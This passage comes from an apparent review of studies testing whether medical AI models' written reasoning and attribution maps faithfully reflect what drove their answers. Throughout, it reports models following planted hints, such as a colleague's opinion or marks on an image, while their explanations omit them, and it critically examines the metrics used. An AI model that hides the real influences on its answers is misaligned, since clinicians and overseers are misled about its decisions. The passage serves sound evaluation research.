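Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, applied this test to 1,804 text-only multiple-choice medical questions. They adapted 1,304 from textbooks and Chinese licensing exams and took 500 from MedMCQA, a public dataset. For each question, they chose two answer options as targets and wrote seven kinds of hint for each target. The hints included a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, an appeal to clinical guidelines and a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer. Each question therefore had 15 prompts, including one without a hint, and seven models produced about 189,000 responses in total. Another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and people checked a subset of its judgments.

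QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84% on the paper's measure of faithfulness, while GPT-4o scored between 20% and 30%. But GPT-4o was the most accurate model without hints (82.8%, against 78.2% for QwQ-32B), and the two closed models, GPT-4o and o4-mini-high, resisted hints about 10 percentage points more often than the open ones. A hospital that chose a model for accuracy or resistance to hints could therefore get one that rarely discloses the hints it follows. Ji and colleagues left o4-mini-high out of the faithfulness results because it often wrote no explicit reasoning.

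The paper describes its faithfulness measure in two incompatible ways. The printed formula divides acknowledged switches by all cases, but a caption calls the score a conditional probability, which suggests dividing by switched answers only. Under the printed formula, a model that never followed a hint would score zero, and a model could score 84% only if it switched its answer in at least 84% of cases. That hardly fits the paper's description of QwQ-32B as more resistant than average, so the scores are probably the share of switched answers in which the model acknowledged the hint.

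The ambiguity affects one of the paper's main findings. Reminders of an earlier answer rarely changed the final answer, but faithfulness under them fell below 10% on average. The small number of switches would automatically produce a low score under the printed formula, and would leave few cases to base the score on under the usual one. Ji and colleagues also describe a trade-off between accuracy and safety, based on a correlation of −0.53 across at most seven models, which could easily be due to chance.

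### Which facts about a patient moved the answer

Planting a hint tests only an influence that a researcher thought to add. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated which facts already in a question affected the answer. Its 30 questions each described a patient visit and came from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. GPT-4o listed the separate facts, or "concepts", in each question and rewrote the question, removing one concept at a time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered every version 50 times.

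The effect of a concept is the difference between the model's answers with and without it, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

effect = Σ *P*(*y*) log [*P*(*y*) ÷ *Q*(*y*)],

where *Q*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *P*(*y*) is its probability once the concept is gone. The effect is zero if nothing changes. With natural logarithms, a model that chose between two options 90–10 and then 60–40 would give an effect of 0.31, and one that moved from 90–10 to 77–23 would give 0.07.

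For each concept, Matton and colleagues also estimated how often the explanations implied that it had influenced the answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' estimated effects. It is 1 if the rates rise exactly in step with the effects, around zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if the explanations tend to cite less influential concepts more often. Because each question has only a few concepts, the team used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

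GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness (90% credible interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals are wide, so the order of the models is uncertain. The positive scores suggest that the explanations reflect what influenced the answers, but only loosely.

One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses hospital meals. Removing her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (an effect of 0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and almost always mentioned her refusal of further treatment (0.10). Claude's score on this question was −0.27, although the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22.

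Omitting mental status, which had a large effect on the answer, is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than mentioning vital signs, which had a small one. A fact can have a small effect because other facts point to the same answer, just as a model may still report an effusion after someone erases the fluid on one side. The low blood pressure may therefore have played a part even though the answer stayed the same without it. Such redundancy can't explain why a fact with a large effect goes unmentioned. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated and that GPT-4o made some errors in the rewriting.

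### Mentioning a cue and resisting it

A model can acknowledge a cue and still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested this in vision-language models by placing cues in the image, the text or both. The tests used coloured polygons, recoloured photographs, and questions about art style and visual similarity, but no medical scans.

The main comparison used 50 polygon scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without a cue. When marks in the image pointed to a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 scenes but mentioned the marks in only four of those explanations. When the researchers added a text hint for the same wrong colour, the model chose it in 49 scenes and mentioned at least one cue in 43 of those explanations. The acknowledgement rate rose from 9% to 88% while the answers got worse, so anyone looking only at the rate would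 have seen a large improvement.

The 88% also obscures how rarely the explanations mentioned the marks in the image. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the text hint, and just eight mentioned the marks. The model may not have detected the marks, or it may have detected them without reporting them. This suggests counting image and text cues separately when testing a medical system that receives a scan and a referral note.

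The pattern did not hold in every test. Adding the text hint led three of the four models tested on polygons to make more errors but fewer silent ones. On recoloured photographs, both rose in all four models. Results from small runs on commercial models also varied by task. A model listed as gpt-6-luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 questions on art style and similarity, without ever mentioning them, but in none of 48 recoloured photographs.

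Asking models to disclose cues did not reliably help. When the prompt asked for visual evidence and any cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the wrong colour 39 times. On 65 recoloured photographs, the same prompt raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%. An AI judge decided which explanations mentioned a cue. Its labels matched the final human labels in 112 of 113 checks, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the main result.

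### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating an omitted cue as proof that an explanation is unfaithful. A model processes information in many parallel ways, and a short text has to leave most of that out. An explanation that omits the Stanford professor but accurately describes other steps that shaped the answer would, in their view, be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

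They first reproduced the usual result. With three small language models and three sets of general questions, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the same explanations, including one that replaced the whole explanation with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the explanations in many settings and for 60% in one. Some of the text clearly affected the answers, although 40% of answers stayed the same even in that setting.

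In another test, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% at *k* = 16. They take the rise with *k* as a sign that models often leave the hint out for brevity. But this chance can only go up with more attempts. If a model mentioned a hint in 13% of explanations, independently each time, the chance over 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A clinician usually reads one explanation, so the chance that a single explanation mentions the hint matters more.

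Zaman and Srivastava respond to this kind of concern by noting that the curves stayed almost flat for two subtler hints, one in the prompt's metadata and one made of black squares beside the suggested option. They argue that random mentions would have made all the curves rise similarly. However, a model that almost never mentions a hint would also produce a nearly flat curve, so the difference does not rule out random mentions.

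Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the influence of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the reasoning written without the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning written with it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

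indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every small model and set of questions, even though none of the explanations mentioned the professor. Some of the hint's influence on the answer therefore passed through the written reasoning.

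An explanation can help cause the model's answer and still misinform the reader. In the X-ray example, the colleague's opinion might lead the model to write that the left angle is blunted, and that sentence might then lead it to answer "yes". A clinician who reads the sentence would not learn that the model had answered "no" before it saw the colleague's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava were responding to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. In one sentence of the 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness but maintain that any notable degree of it is a dangerous risk. Their definition of faithfulness explains more of the disagreement than this reply does. It requires an explanation to disclose all the critical causes of an answer, though not every internal computation. A hint that reverses the answer is a critical cause,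 so an explanation that omits it is unfaithful by this definition, however much the rest of the text contributed to the answer.

The stricter definition seems more suitable for medical use, because the influence an explanation leaves out is often what a clinician most needs to know. Barez and colleagues also found that 14 of 35 medical AI papers that used stated reasoning treated it as a true account of the model's computation and built a method or safety argument on it. A low acknowledgement rate shows that important influences go unreported, but Zaman and Srivastava are right on the narrower point that it does not show the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

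Both sides depend on deciding correctly whether an explanation mentions a hint. The AI judge in Zaman and Srivastava's study matched human labels 80% of the time, but mentions were rare. Only 36% of the explanations it marked as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

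### Changing one clinical detail in the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) had a language model write out its reasoning, then edited that reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They inserted mistakes, cut the text short, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same under all of these edits, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to medical images in *Position, Not Provenance*. Their test, CoT-Mediate, changes one clinical detail in what the model has already written. They contrast it with work by Moll and colleagues (2025), who added cues such as a fake radiologist's opinion to questions about chest X-rays before the model wrote anything. They tested LLaVA-Med, a 7-billion-parameter biomedical model, and MedGemma-4B, a smaller medical model built on Gemma 3, on 1,000 VQA-RAD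 questions each. The main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that VQA-RAD marks as closed, most of which ask for "yes" or "no".

In an invented example, the question is "Is the effusion on the right side?" The model writes "There is fluid at the right lung base" and answers "yes". GPT-4o-mini then changes "right" to "left" and derives the implied answer, which is the one someone would give from the edited sentence alone. In this case it is "no". The researchers then give the model the edited sentence with the same image and question, and classify its new answer.

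| New answer | Classification | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Faithful mediation | The answer followed the edited reasoning |
| "Yes" | Decoupled | The answer stayed the same despite the edit |
| Neither, such as "unclear" | Reactive-incoherent | The answer changed, but not to the implied one |

If the question had been "Is there an effusion?", the same edit would have left the implied answer at "yes". Such cases can't distinguish a model that uses its reasoning from one that ignores it, so only cases whose implied answer differs from the original answer are eligible. The Mediation Faithfulness Score is

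score = faithful mediations ÷ eligible cases.

Checking for the implied answer is a better test than counting changed answers, since a model that answered at random would also change its answer often. Bhowal and colleagues also reworded the reasoning without altering any clinical facts. This changed at most 3.3% of answers, so wording alone does not explain the much larger effects of the clinical edits.

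"Faithful" has a narrow meaning here. The X-ray in the example does show fluid on the right, so the model earns a point by changing a correct answer to a false one. When the researchers presented the edited text as evidence, MedGemma's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. The score therefore doesn't measure how well a model reads scans, and a model that read them accurately and kept its correct answers despite the edits would score badly.

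### Why one model gets two verdicts

Bhowal and colleagues gave the edited reasoning back to the model in two ways. In re-prompting, they put the text in a new prompt under the label "Evidence" and told the model to base its answer only on that text. In prefix-forcing, they put the text where the model's own reasoning would be, as if the model had just written it, and the model only had to add the answer.

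| Result on eligible questions | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, as own reasoning | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, as own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful mediation (the score) | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Decoupled | 63.7% | 23.8% | 44.1% | 38.4% |
| Reactive-incoherent | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med looks mostly unfaithful in one column and mostly faithful in the next, even though both use the same kind of edit and the same images. On the 460 questions eligible under both methods, the difference was 39.8 points (95% confidence interval 35.2 to 44.6). For MedGemma it was 4.9 points (0.3 to 9.3), with a *p* value of 0.036. The paper states that every claimed effect survives correction for multiple comparisons, but a *p* value of 0.036 would not remain significant after correction for even two comparisons. The gap is well established for LLaVA-Med but doubtful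 for MedGemma.

The two methods give different results because they set the model different tasks. In re-prompting, the model receives a claim from outside and may accept it, weigh it against the image, or simply obey an instruction to trust it. Obeying does not show that the model used its own reasoning when it first answered. To measure the effect of obedience, the researchers removed the instruction. MedGemma then changed its answer on 46.9% of questions instead of 55.9%, so about a sixth of its apparent faithfulness came from following the instruction. LLaVA-Med's rate rose only slightly, from 36.3% to 38.0%.

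In prefix-forcing, no outside speaker presents the reasoning to the model, and Bhowal and colleagues call it a strictly stronger test than re-prompting. They also call the re-prompting score a lower bound on how much a model relies on its reasoning. That holds for the averages of these two models, but it isn't guaranteed elsewhere, because a model that follows instructions closely could score higher under re-prompting when told to trust the text.

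Prefix-forcing results are hard to interpret because a language model tends to continue any text consistently. After "There is fluid at the left lung base", "no" is the natural next word, whoever wrote the sentence. The result shows that the answer depends on the text in that position, but not why the model wrote the original sentence. The wording of the question might have led the model to write "There is fluid at the right lung base", which then led it to answer "yes". CoT-Mediate would count this explanation as faithful, even though it doesn't mention the influence of the question's wording. Bhowal and colleagues' claim that an auditor who reads the reasoning "is reading the thing that produced the answer" is therefore too strong.

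Edited reasoning may also affect a model's answer mainly because it gives the answer away. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this with 50 recoloured photographs and misleading cues. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 30 times when they placed reasoning from a cue-free run before the answer, 38 times when they supplied only the answer from that run, and once when they supplied the reasoning with the answer removed. In this case, nearly all of the effect came from the answer contained in the text.

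The same problem could inflate the CoT-Mediate scores. The most common edits changed whether a finding was present or absent, and "there is no effusion" practically answers "Is there an effusion?" Under prefix-forcing, these edits made up 59% of LLaVA-Med's eligible cases and 42% of MedGemma's, and the models scored 86.0% and 74.3% on them. Without these edits, the overall scores would be about 55% and 52%. A control that supplied only the implied answer would show how much of the remaining score depends on the reasoning.

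Barez and colleagues raise a related concern about all tests that edit reasoning. A model may behave differently simply because the edited text is something it would never have written. This concern applies especially to LLaVA-Med, which wrote only about 11 words per question and did not use the requested format for its reasoning. The prefix-forcing test still placed its text inside that format. LLaVA-Med therefore faced less natural text than the other model, and it also had the larger gap between methods.

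### How the edits were made, and how far the results reach

Some of the edits may also have been larger than intended. The researchers wanted to change exactly one detail, but they also asked for an overlap below 0.75 between the sets of words in the old and new texts:

overlap = words in both texts ÷ words in either text.

"There is fluid at the right lung base" has eight different words. If "right" is changed to "left", the two versions share seven of nine different words, an overlap of 0.78, so the rule would reject this ideal edit. Any one-word substitution in a text of seven or more different words also fails. After three attempts by GPT-4o-mini, the program kept the least similar version. The average overlap was 0.76 for LLaVA-Med and 0.86 for MedGemma, so many edits must have failed the rule, and others may have passed by changing more than one word.

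The experiment used only two small models and one dataset, but LLaVA-Med's result is enough to show that the method of injection can reverse a verdict. The result also held on the 216 closed questions that both models were asked, where LLaVA-Med's score rose from 30.4% to 78.2%. Anyone who reports a score of this kind should therefore say how they injected the text.

The CoT-Mediate scores themselves can't stand in for those of larger systems. LLaVA-Med was right on only 57.2% of yes/no questions, not far above chance, and a model with little idea of the answer may be easier to sway. Its reasoning was usually a single short sentence, whereas current reasoning models can write pages. Zaman and Srivastava found that Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, sometimes responded to its own hint-influenced reasoning in the opposite direction from smaller models. Results on yes/no questions also provide little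 evidence about full radiology reports.

### Source labels, missing images, and left and right

Bhowal and colleagues also presented the same edited text under four labels, without the instruction to trust it. The table gives the share of eligible answers that changed.

| Label on the text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
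| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma followed text attributed to a student slightly less often than text attributed to a senior radiologist, a statistically significant difference of 3.6 points. LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference between the two, but it followed text least often when the label described the text as the model's own. It adopted the implied answer in 16.0% of those cases, compared with 73.5% when the text was placed where its own reasoning would be.

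Naming either human source lowered LLaVA-Med's rate by 11 to 13 points compared with "Evidence", and the "own finding" label lowered it by about 8 more. Bhowal and colleagues attribute the variation entirely to the "own finding" label, which overlooks the drop from naming a human source. LLaVA-Med may follow unattributed text more readily than text from any named source.

When the researchers replaced the scan with a plain grey image, both models followed the edited text more often. MedGemma's rate of changed answers rose from 55.9% to 68.3%, so the real image had some influence on its answers, even though it was prompted to rely only on the text. LLaVA-Med's rate rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%, which suggests that the image had little influence on its answers to begin with. This reading is more natural than that of Bhowal and colleagues, who take the small change as a sign that LLaVA-Med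 retains more of the visual information. It would also fit the mirage effect, in which models describe images that nobody supplied.

Edits that swapped left and right had little effect. When the text was presented as evidence, LLaVA-Med followed one of 29 such edits and MedGemma followed 10 of 38. When the text was put in the place of the model's own reasoning, the numbers rose to five and 18. If a model would give the same answer whether it wrote "left" or "right", a surgeon can't rely on that word as the basis for the answer, and confusing the two sides can lead to operations on the wrong part of the body.

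Left–right edits had the lowest score in three of the four combinations of model and method, although the paper says they did in all four. The exception was MedGemma with prefix-forcing, which followed 47.4% of left–right edits, compared with 42.1% of location edits and 38.5% of density edits.

The low scores may also partly reflect mistakes by GPT-4o-mini. It was instructed to make an edit that would change the answer, which could have led it to record a changed answer even when the edit didn't change it. For example, if the question was "Is there an effusion?" and GPT-4o-mini changed "right" to "left", the correct implied answer would still be "yes". If GPT-4o-mini recorded "no", a model that answered "yes" would be wrongly counted as decoupled. Left–right edits are especially prone to this error because the side often doesn't affect the answer to a yes/no question. No radiologist checked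 the implied answers, though there are only 67 left–right edits to review.

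## Tests of whether highlighted image regions drove the answer

Many medical AI tools explain an answer with an attribution map, which highlights the parts of the image that the model supposedly relied on. If a model reports an effusion and the map highlights the left lung base, a radiologist can quickly see that the location is plausible. But the model may not have used that region, so maps need the same kind of testing as written reasoning.

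### How attribution maps are made

Most vision-language models divide an image into a grid of patches. As a model writes each word, it computes attention weights, which set how much information it takes from each patch. An attention map displays these weights as colours. The weights show where information came from at one stage of the computation, but later stages may make little use of it.

Gradient methods calculate how much the answer's probability would change if each pixel or internal feature changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used example, combines these gradients with the activity of one layer of the network. Both attention and gradient maps require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't make them for closed commercial systems.

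Occlusion needs only the model's output probabilities. The researcher covers one patch at a time and calculates

importance of a patch = probability of the answer with the full image − probability with the patch covered.

Hiding parts of the image tests cause more directly, but it can miss redundant evidence, such as fluid on both sides of the chest. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes the reverse procedure. The researchers show the model one horizontal or vertical strip at a time, ask whether it contains the thing in question, and multiply the row and column scores to make a map. The map shows which parts are enough on their own, rather than which parts are necessary for the answer. On questions about text in everyday photographs, greying out the eighth of the image that this map highlighted most changed 53% of correct answers, compared with 49% for occlusion maps, 19% for attention maps and 8%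 for random regions. The experiments did not include medical scans.

Finally, a user can ask the model for the coordinates of the image region it used as evidence. The reply is also generated text, so it is open to the same doubts as the model's stated reasoning.

### Why overlap with a radiologist's box is not enough

Researchers often compare the regions a map highlights with a box that a radiologist drew around the finding. This tests whether the map locates the disease, but not whether the model used that region to answer. A map can match the box even when the model answered from the question's wording, and a faithful map will miss the box when the model relied on something elsewhere in the image.

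*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared attention maps with both boxes and occlusion maps, which measure the effect of covering each image patch. On 637 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, attention in the base version of MedGemma-4B covered 3.7% of the true box, 4.2% of a shifted box and 5.2% of a random box far away. The correlation between attention and the effect of covering each patch was −0.10 for this model and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlation for MedGemma was +0.06. These correlations are all close to zero, so the attention maps revealed very little about which patches mattered.

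In LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, attention to image regions correlated positively (0.14) with those regions' effects on the answer. However, the model gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time, so those effects were tiny.

The occlusion maps are an imperfect standard too. For most models, each patch covered only 1/256 of the image, which can hardly hide an enlarged heart, so noise may partly explain the weak correlation. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that, on another dataset, no vision-language map placed more than 22% of its highlighting inside radiologists' outlines. However, one of the two ordinary X-ray classifiers they used as positive controls reached only 20.9%.

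### How MedGround-Bench selects its cases

A better test would start with cases where the box is known to matter to the model. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedGround-Bench for this purpose. Its 6,170 questions come from ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, three chest X-ray datasets with expert boxes. Each question asks whether the image shows evidence of a finding that the experts marked, so the correct answer is always "yes".

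They then filtered the questions separately for each model:

1. The model answers the question, and the researchers keep it only if the answer is correct.
2. RadEdit, an AI image editor, removes the finding from the boxed region. The model's answer must change to "no".
3. RadEdit edits everything outside the box, once to remove the finding and once to remove any abnormality. The answer must stay "yes" both times.

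Suppose the box surrounds a blunted left costophrenic angle. To pass, the model has to output "no" when the editor restores a sharp angle there, and "yes" when the editor changes the rest of the chest. Without the second edit, a model might pass by reacting to any alteration.

Six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters went through this process in two modes, either answering directly or writing out reasoning steps first. This left 3,940 samples (1,880 direct and 2,060 reasoning), about 5% of the roughly 74,000 possible combinations. Each sample pairs a question with a model, so the same X-ray can appear several times.

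### Scoring a map

Xiong and colleagues converted each map to boxes and compared them with the expert boxes using three main measures:

intersection over union (IoU) = area in both ÷ area in either,

precision = area in both ÷ highlighted area,

recall = area in both ÷ area of the expert box.

If a lesion fills 8% of an image and a map highlights the whole image, recall is 100% because the map covers the entire lesion. Precision is 8% because the lesion makes up only 8% of the highlighted area. IoU is also 8%, since the intersection is the lesion and the union is the whole image. Recall alone would therefore give this useless map a perfect score.

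Gradient-weighted attention, an established method that combines attention weights with gradients, came very close to this, with a recall of 100% on VinDr-CXR and an IoU and precision of 7.7%. The table gives results for the direct mode, including those for MedFocus, the new method that Xiong and colleagues propose.

| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, PadChest-GR | IoU, VinDr-CXR | Precision, VinDr-CXR | Recall, VinDr-CXR |
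|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for coordinates | 8.2% | 7.6% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| Attention (one selected head) | 15.9% | 14.3% | 6.9% | 11.1% | 23.5% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 20.6% | 13.6% | 22.1% | 43.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 20.3% | 8.5% | 12.0% | 68.9% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 22.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 100% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 33.0% | 14.9% | 16.0% | 79.9% |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, even though it highlighted almost the whole image. The expert boxes in ImaGenome cover about 39% of the image on average, so a map of the whole image scores about 39% there. An IoU therefore means little without the score a whole-image map would get on the same data.

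The conversion to boxes also affects the scores. It normally kept only the brightest tenth of each map, which penalizes methods whose evidence covers a wide area. Tuning this threshold on separate questions raised the average IoU from 14.0% to 25.3% for attention, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients (another gradient method) and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. By the same average, the tuned maps did no better than highlighting the whole image, which would have scored about 26%.

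Occlusion looks better when measured by precision. It reached 22% on VinDr-CXR, compared with roughly 8% expected from a randomly placed highlight. Its maps tended to fall in the right place but often missed much of the box.

A map can miss part of the box and still be faithful. Suppose the box fills 8% of the image but the model uses only the sharpest edge of the lesion, which fills 2%. A map of exactly that edge has 100% precision but an IoU of only 25%. A looser map that covers the whole box and an equal area around it has an IoU of 50%. The filter establishes that something inside the box mattered, but not that all of it did, while IoU is highest when a map matches the whole box.

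### How MedFocus works, and why it may have an advantage

MedFocus starts from anatomy. It locates 11 regions, such as the heart outline, each lung and each costophrenic angle, by matching the X-ray to a normal one on which the regions are already marked. It then blacks out a box around each region, and around four left–right pairs together, and measures how much less likely the model's original output becomes:

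effect = Σ max(0, log *p*(word, full image) − log *p*(word, region blacked out)).

The sum runs over the words (strictly, word fragments) of the original output. MedFocus highlights the region with the largest effect. If every region leaves the output at least 75% as likely as before, MedFocus highlights the entire image instead.

Xiong and colleagues also blacked out a control box of the same size elsewhere in the image, to check that the model was not just reacting to a black rectangle. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the selected region blacked out and 0.57 with the control box blacked out, so the selected region mattered more to the answer.

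MedFocus's lead on the benchmark is harder to interpret. It scored best on ImaGenome, one of the three datasets in the test, but the 11 regions it chose from also come from ImaGenome, so they were much the same as the regions in that dataset's annotations. On VinDr-CXR, it beat occlusion by only about one point of IoU and had lower precision. It selected the left lung, alone or with the right, in 59% to 75% of direct samples, depending on the dataset. When the finding was a small nodule or a piece of metal, it tended to highlight most of a lung or the chest.

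The size of the regions may explain much of the difference from ordinary occlusion, which covered squares of 8 by 8 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, each about 0.1% of the image. A fairer comparison would use larger patches for occlusion, or run MedFocus with arbitrarily placed boxes of the same sizes as its regions.

The averages also give more weight to models with more surviving samples. The two MedGemma models supplied 63% of the direct ImaGenome samples and had the highest scores there. If all six models counted equally, MedFocus's IoU on ImaGenome would be 49.9% instead of 54.3%.

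Xiong and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the top-scoring method, MedFocus, though they did not use MedFocus to select the samples. The choice of settings is unlikely to explain MedFocus's lead, because its average IoU stayed between 34% and 38% across all the settings they report. A test by another group, on boxes that do not follow ImaGenome's regions, would be more convincing.

### What the filter leaves out

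The benchmark contains only correct answers that depended on the expert's box. Its scores therefore don't measure how maps perform when the model is wrong, or right for a bad reason, which is when a clinician most needs one. They also don't cover "no" answers, where there is no lesion to box.

Gemma3-4B, a general model, answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly in the direct mode, but only 3% of all questions passed the whole filter. MedGemma-4B answered 58% correctly, and 20% passed. Gemma3-4B may have said "yes" to almost everything. But a correct answer can also fail the filter if the editor did not fully remove the finding, or if the model used real evidence outside the box. For example, an enlarged heart is usually judged by its width relative to the chest.

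RadEdit may also leave traces that people can't see but a model can detect. The background edits partly control for this, since they must leave the answer unchanged, but a trace next to the lesion could affect the answer differently from one elsewhere. The paper reports no radiologist review of the edited images, which would at least show whether the finding had disappeared and whether anything else had changed.

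Xiong and colleagues used only chest X-rays because no other kind of medical image had both large sets of boxes drawn by experts and a publicly available editor that can change one region. Their results therefore can't be assumed to hold for CT or MRI.

### Training models to mark the region first

A different approach is to teach a model to mark the relevant region before it answers. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assembled about 12,000 brain MRI slices from 64 people, some with dementia. Three doctors drew boxes around the relevant areas, described what they saw and graded the brain shrinkage. A model trained on this material writes the box coordinates, then the description and grade, and finally a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia.

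The most useful experiment varied the boxes used to train ExGra-Med, a medical model with 7 billion parameters.

| What the model learned to write | Accuracy of the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 49.4% |
| Description, grade and diagnosis, without boxes | 44.4% |
| The same, with boxes taken from other images | 55.4% |
| The same, with the correct expert boxes | 60.4% |

Training with the correct boxes gave the best result, 11 points above training on the diagnosis alone. But boxes from the wrong images also raised accuracy by 11 points over no boxes, and using the correct ones added only five more. Brain slices look alike, so a box from the wrong image may sometimes have fitted, but much of the benefit still seems to come from something other than accurate locations.

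The five-point difference is also uncertain because the 1,542 test slices came from only nine people. Five points is about 77 slices, less than half the average number per person.

The trained model's own boxes had an average IoU of 25.3% with the experts' boxes, compared with 4.3% after training on boxes and reasoning generated by GPT-4.1. Supplying the correct boxes at test time raised diagnostic accuracy by only about two points, but supplying the correct descriptions as well raised it to 99%. The diagnosis clearly depended on the description, which may have nearly revealed the diagnosis, but the link from the box to the description was weak. Drawing the boxes on the image gave an accuracy of 73%, compared with 62% for writing their coordinates. Le-Duc and colleagues regard faithful reasoning as an open problem.

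These experiments changed the boxes but not the brain tissue inside them, so they do not show whether the diagnosis would change if the marked area looked healthy.

In *Localizing Before Answering*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers about chest X-rays depended on the region where they reported disease. When a model reported disease in, say, the left lower lung, they replaced that region with the left lower lung of a patient without that diagnosis. A model that relied on the region should then switch from "yes" to "no". Gemini 1.5 switched in about 40% of cases, GPT-4o in 56% to 58%, and LLaVA-Med, after further training on the benchmark's data, in 68% to 70%. They did not test a matching replacement elsewhere in the image, so some models may have switched because the edited image looked odd.

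The same researchers trained LLaVA-Med to outline the relevant area before answering and then strengthened its attention to that area. The share of switched answers rose by about four percentage points on one dataset and two on the other. In a separate breakdown, where the figures were somewhat higher overall, the model switched in 74.3% of cases without the outlining step and 73.8% with that step alone, so learning to mark the right region did not make the answers depend on it more.

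## How well experts agree on hallucinations in clinical images

Tests of highlighted regions use boxes that radiologists drew, and hallucination counts depend on people's judgments of what is false. If two experts mark the same output differently, the reported rate depends partly on who marked it.

### False images and false statements

"Hallucination" here covers two problems. AI software that reconstructs, denoises or synthesises a scan may add a structure that the patient does not have. A vision-language model may also make a false statement about a genuine scan.

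An error that one system adds to an image can carry over into another system's report. For example, a denoising program might add a false bright spot to the liver on a PET scan, which shows how much of a radioactive tracer each tissue takes up. If a second system then reports the spot, its report matches the image but is wrong about the patient. A reader who compares the report only with the denoised image would approve it.

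| Possible standard of truth | For a structure in an AI-processed image | For a statement about a real image |
|---|---|---|
| A phantom (a test object of known shape) | Exact, but much simpler than a patient | Rarely useful, since it has no disease to describe |
| A fuller or second scan | Usually the best standard, although noise and movement also cause differences | A CT scan can settle some questions about an X-ray |
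| Pathology or follow-up | Can show whether a suspected lesion exists, but only for some patients | The same |
| A panel of readers | Weak unless the readers also see a reference scan | Often the only standard for faint findings |

Phantoms often contain simple discs, wires or bars. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that good results on such objects do not show how an AI method behaves on patients. They instead use a scan made with complete data as the reference. This reference is also imperfect, because two complete scans of the same object differ in their finest detail, where noise dominates.

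One method compares small patches of the AI image with the same patches of a reference image at several levels of detail, from coarse shapes to fine edges. At each level, it calculates a correlation, which is 1 if the patches match exactly. If the correlation drops below a set value at too coarse a level, the method flags the patch as a possible hallucination. Researchers set the cutoff in advance, using either examples that experts have confirmed or imaging theory. A stricter cutoff catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms, so two laboratories with different cutoffs could report different hallucination rates for the same images.

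Sometimes experts have no reference standard to judge against. Granstedt and colleagues note that an image generated from random noise does not belong to any patient. A reviewer can only check it for anatomical errors, such as several optic discs in one eye. A hospital that uses AI to shorten a scan will not normally perform the long scan as well for comparison. If a patient with a faint shadow on an X-ray never has a biopsy or another scan, a panel can vote on what the shadow is, but nobody can confirm the majority's answer.

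### Two experts and 50 images

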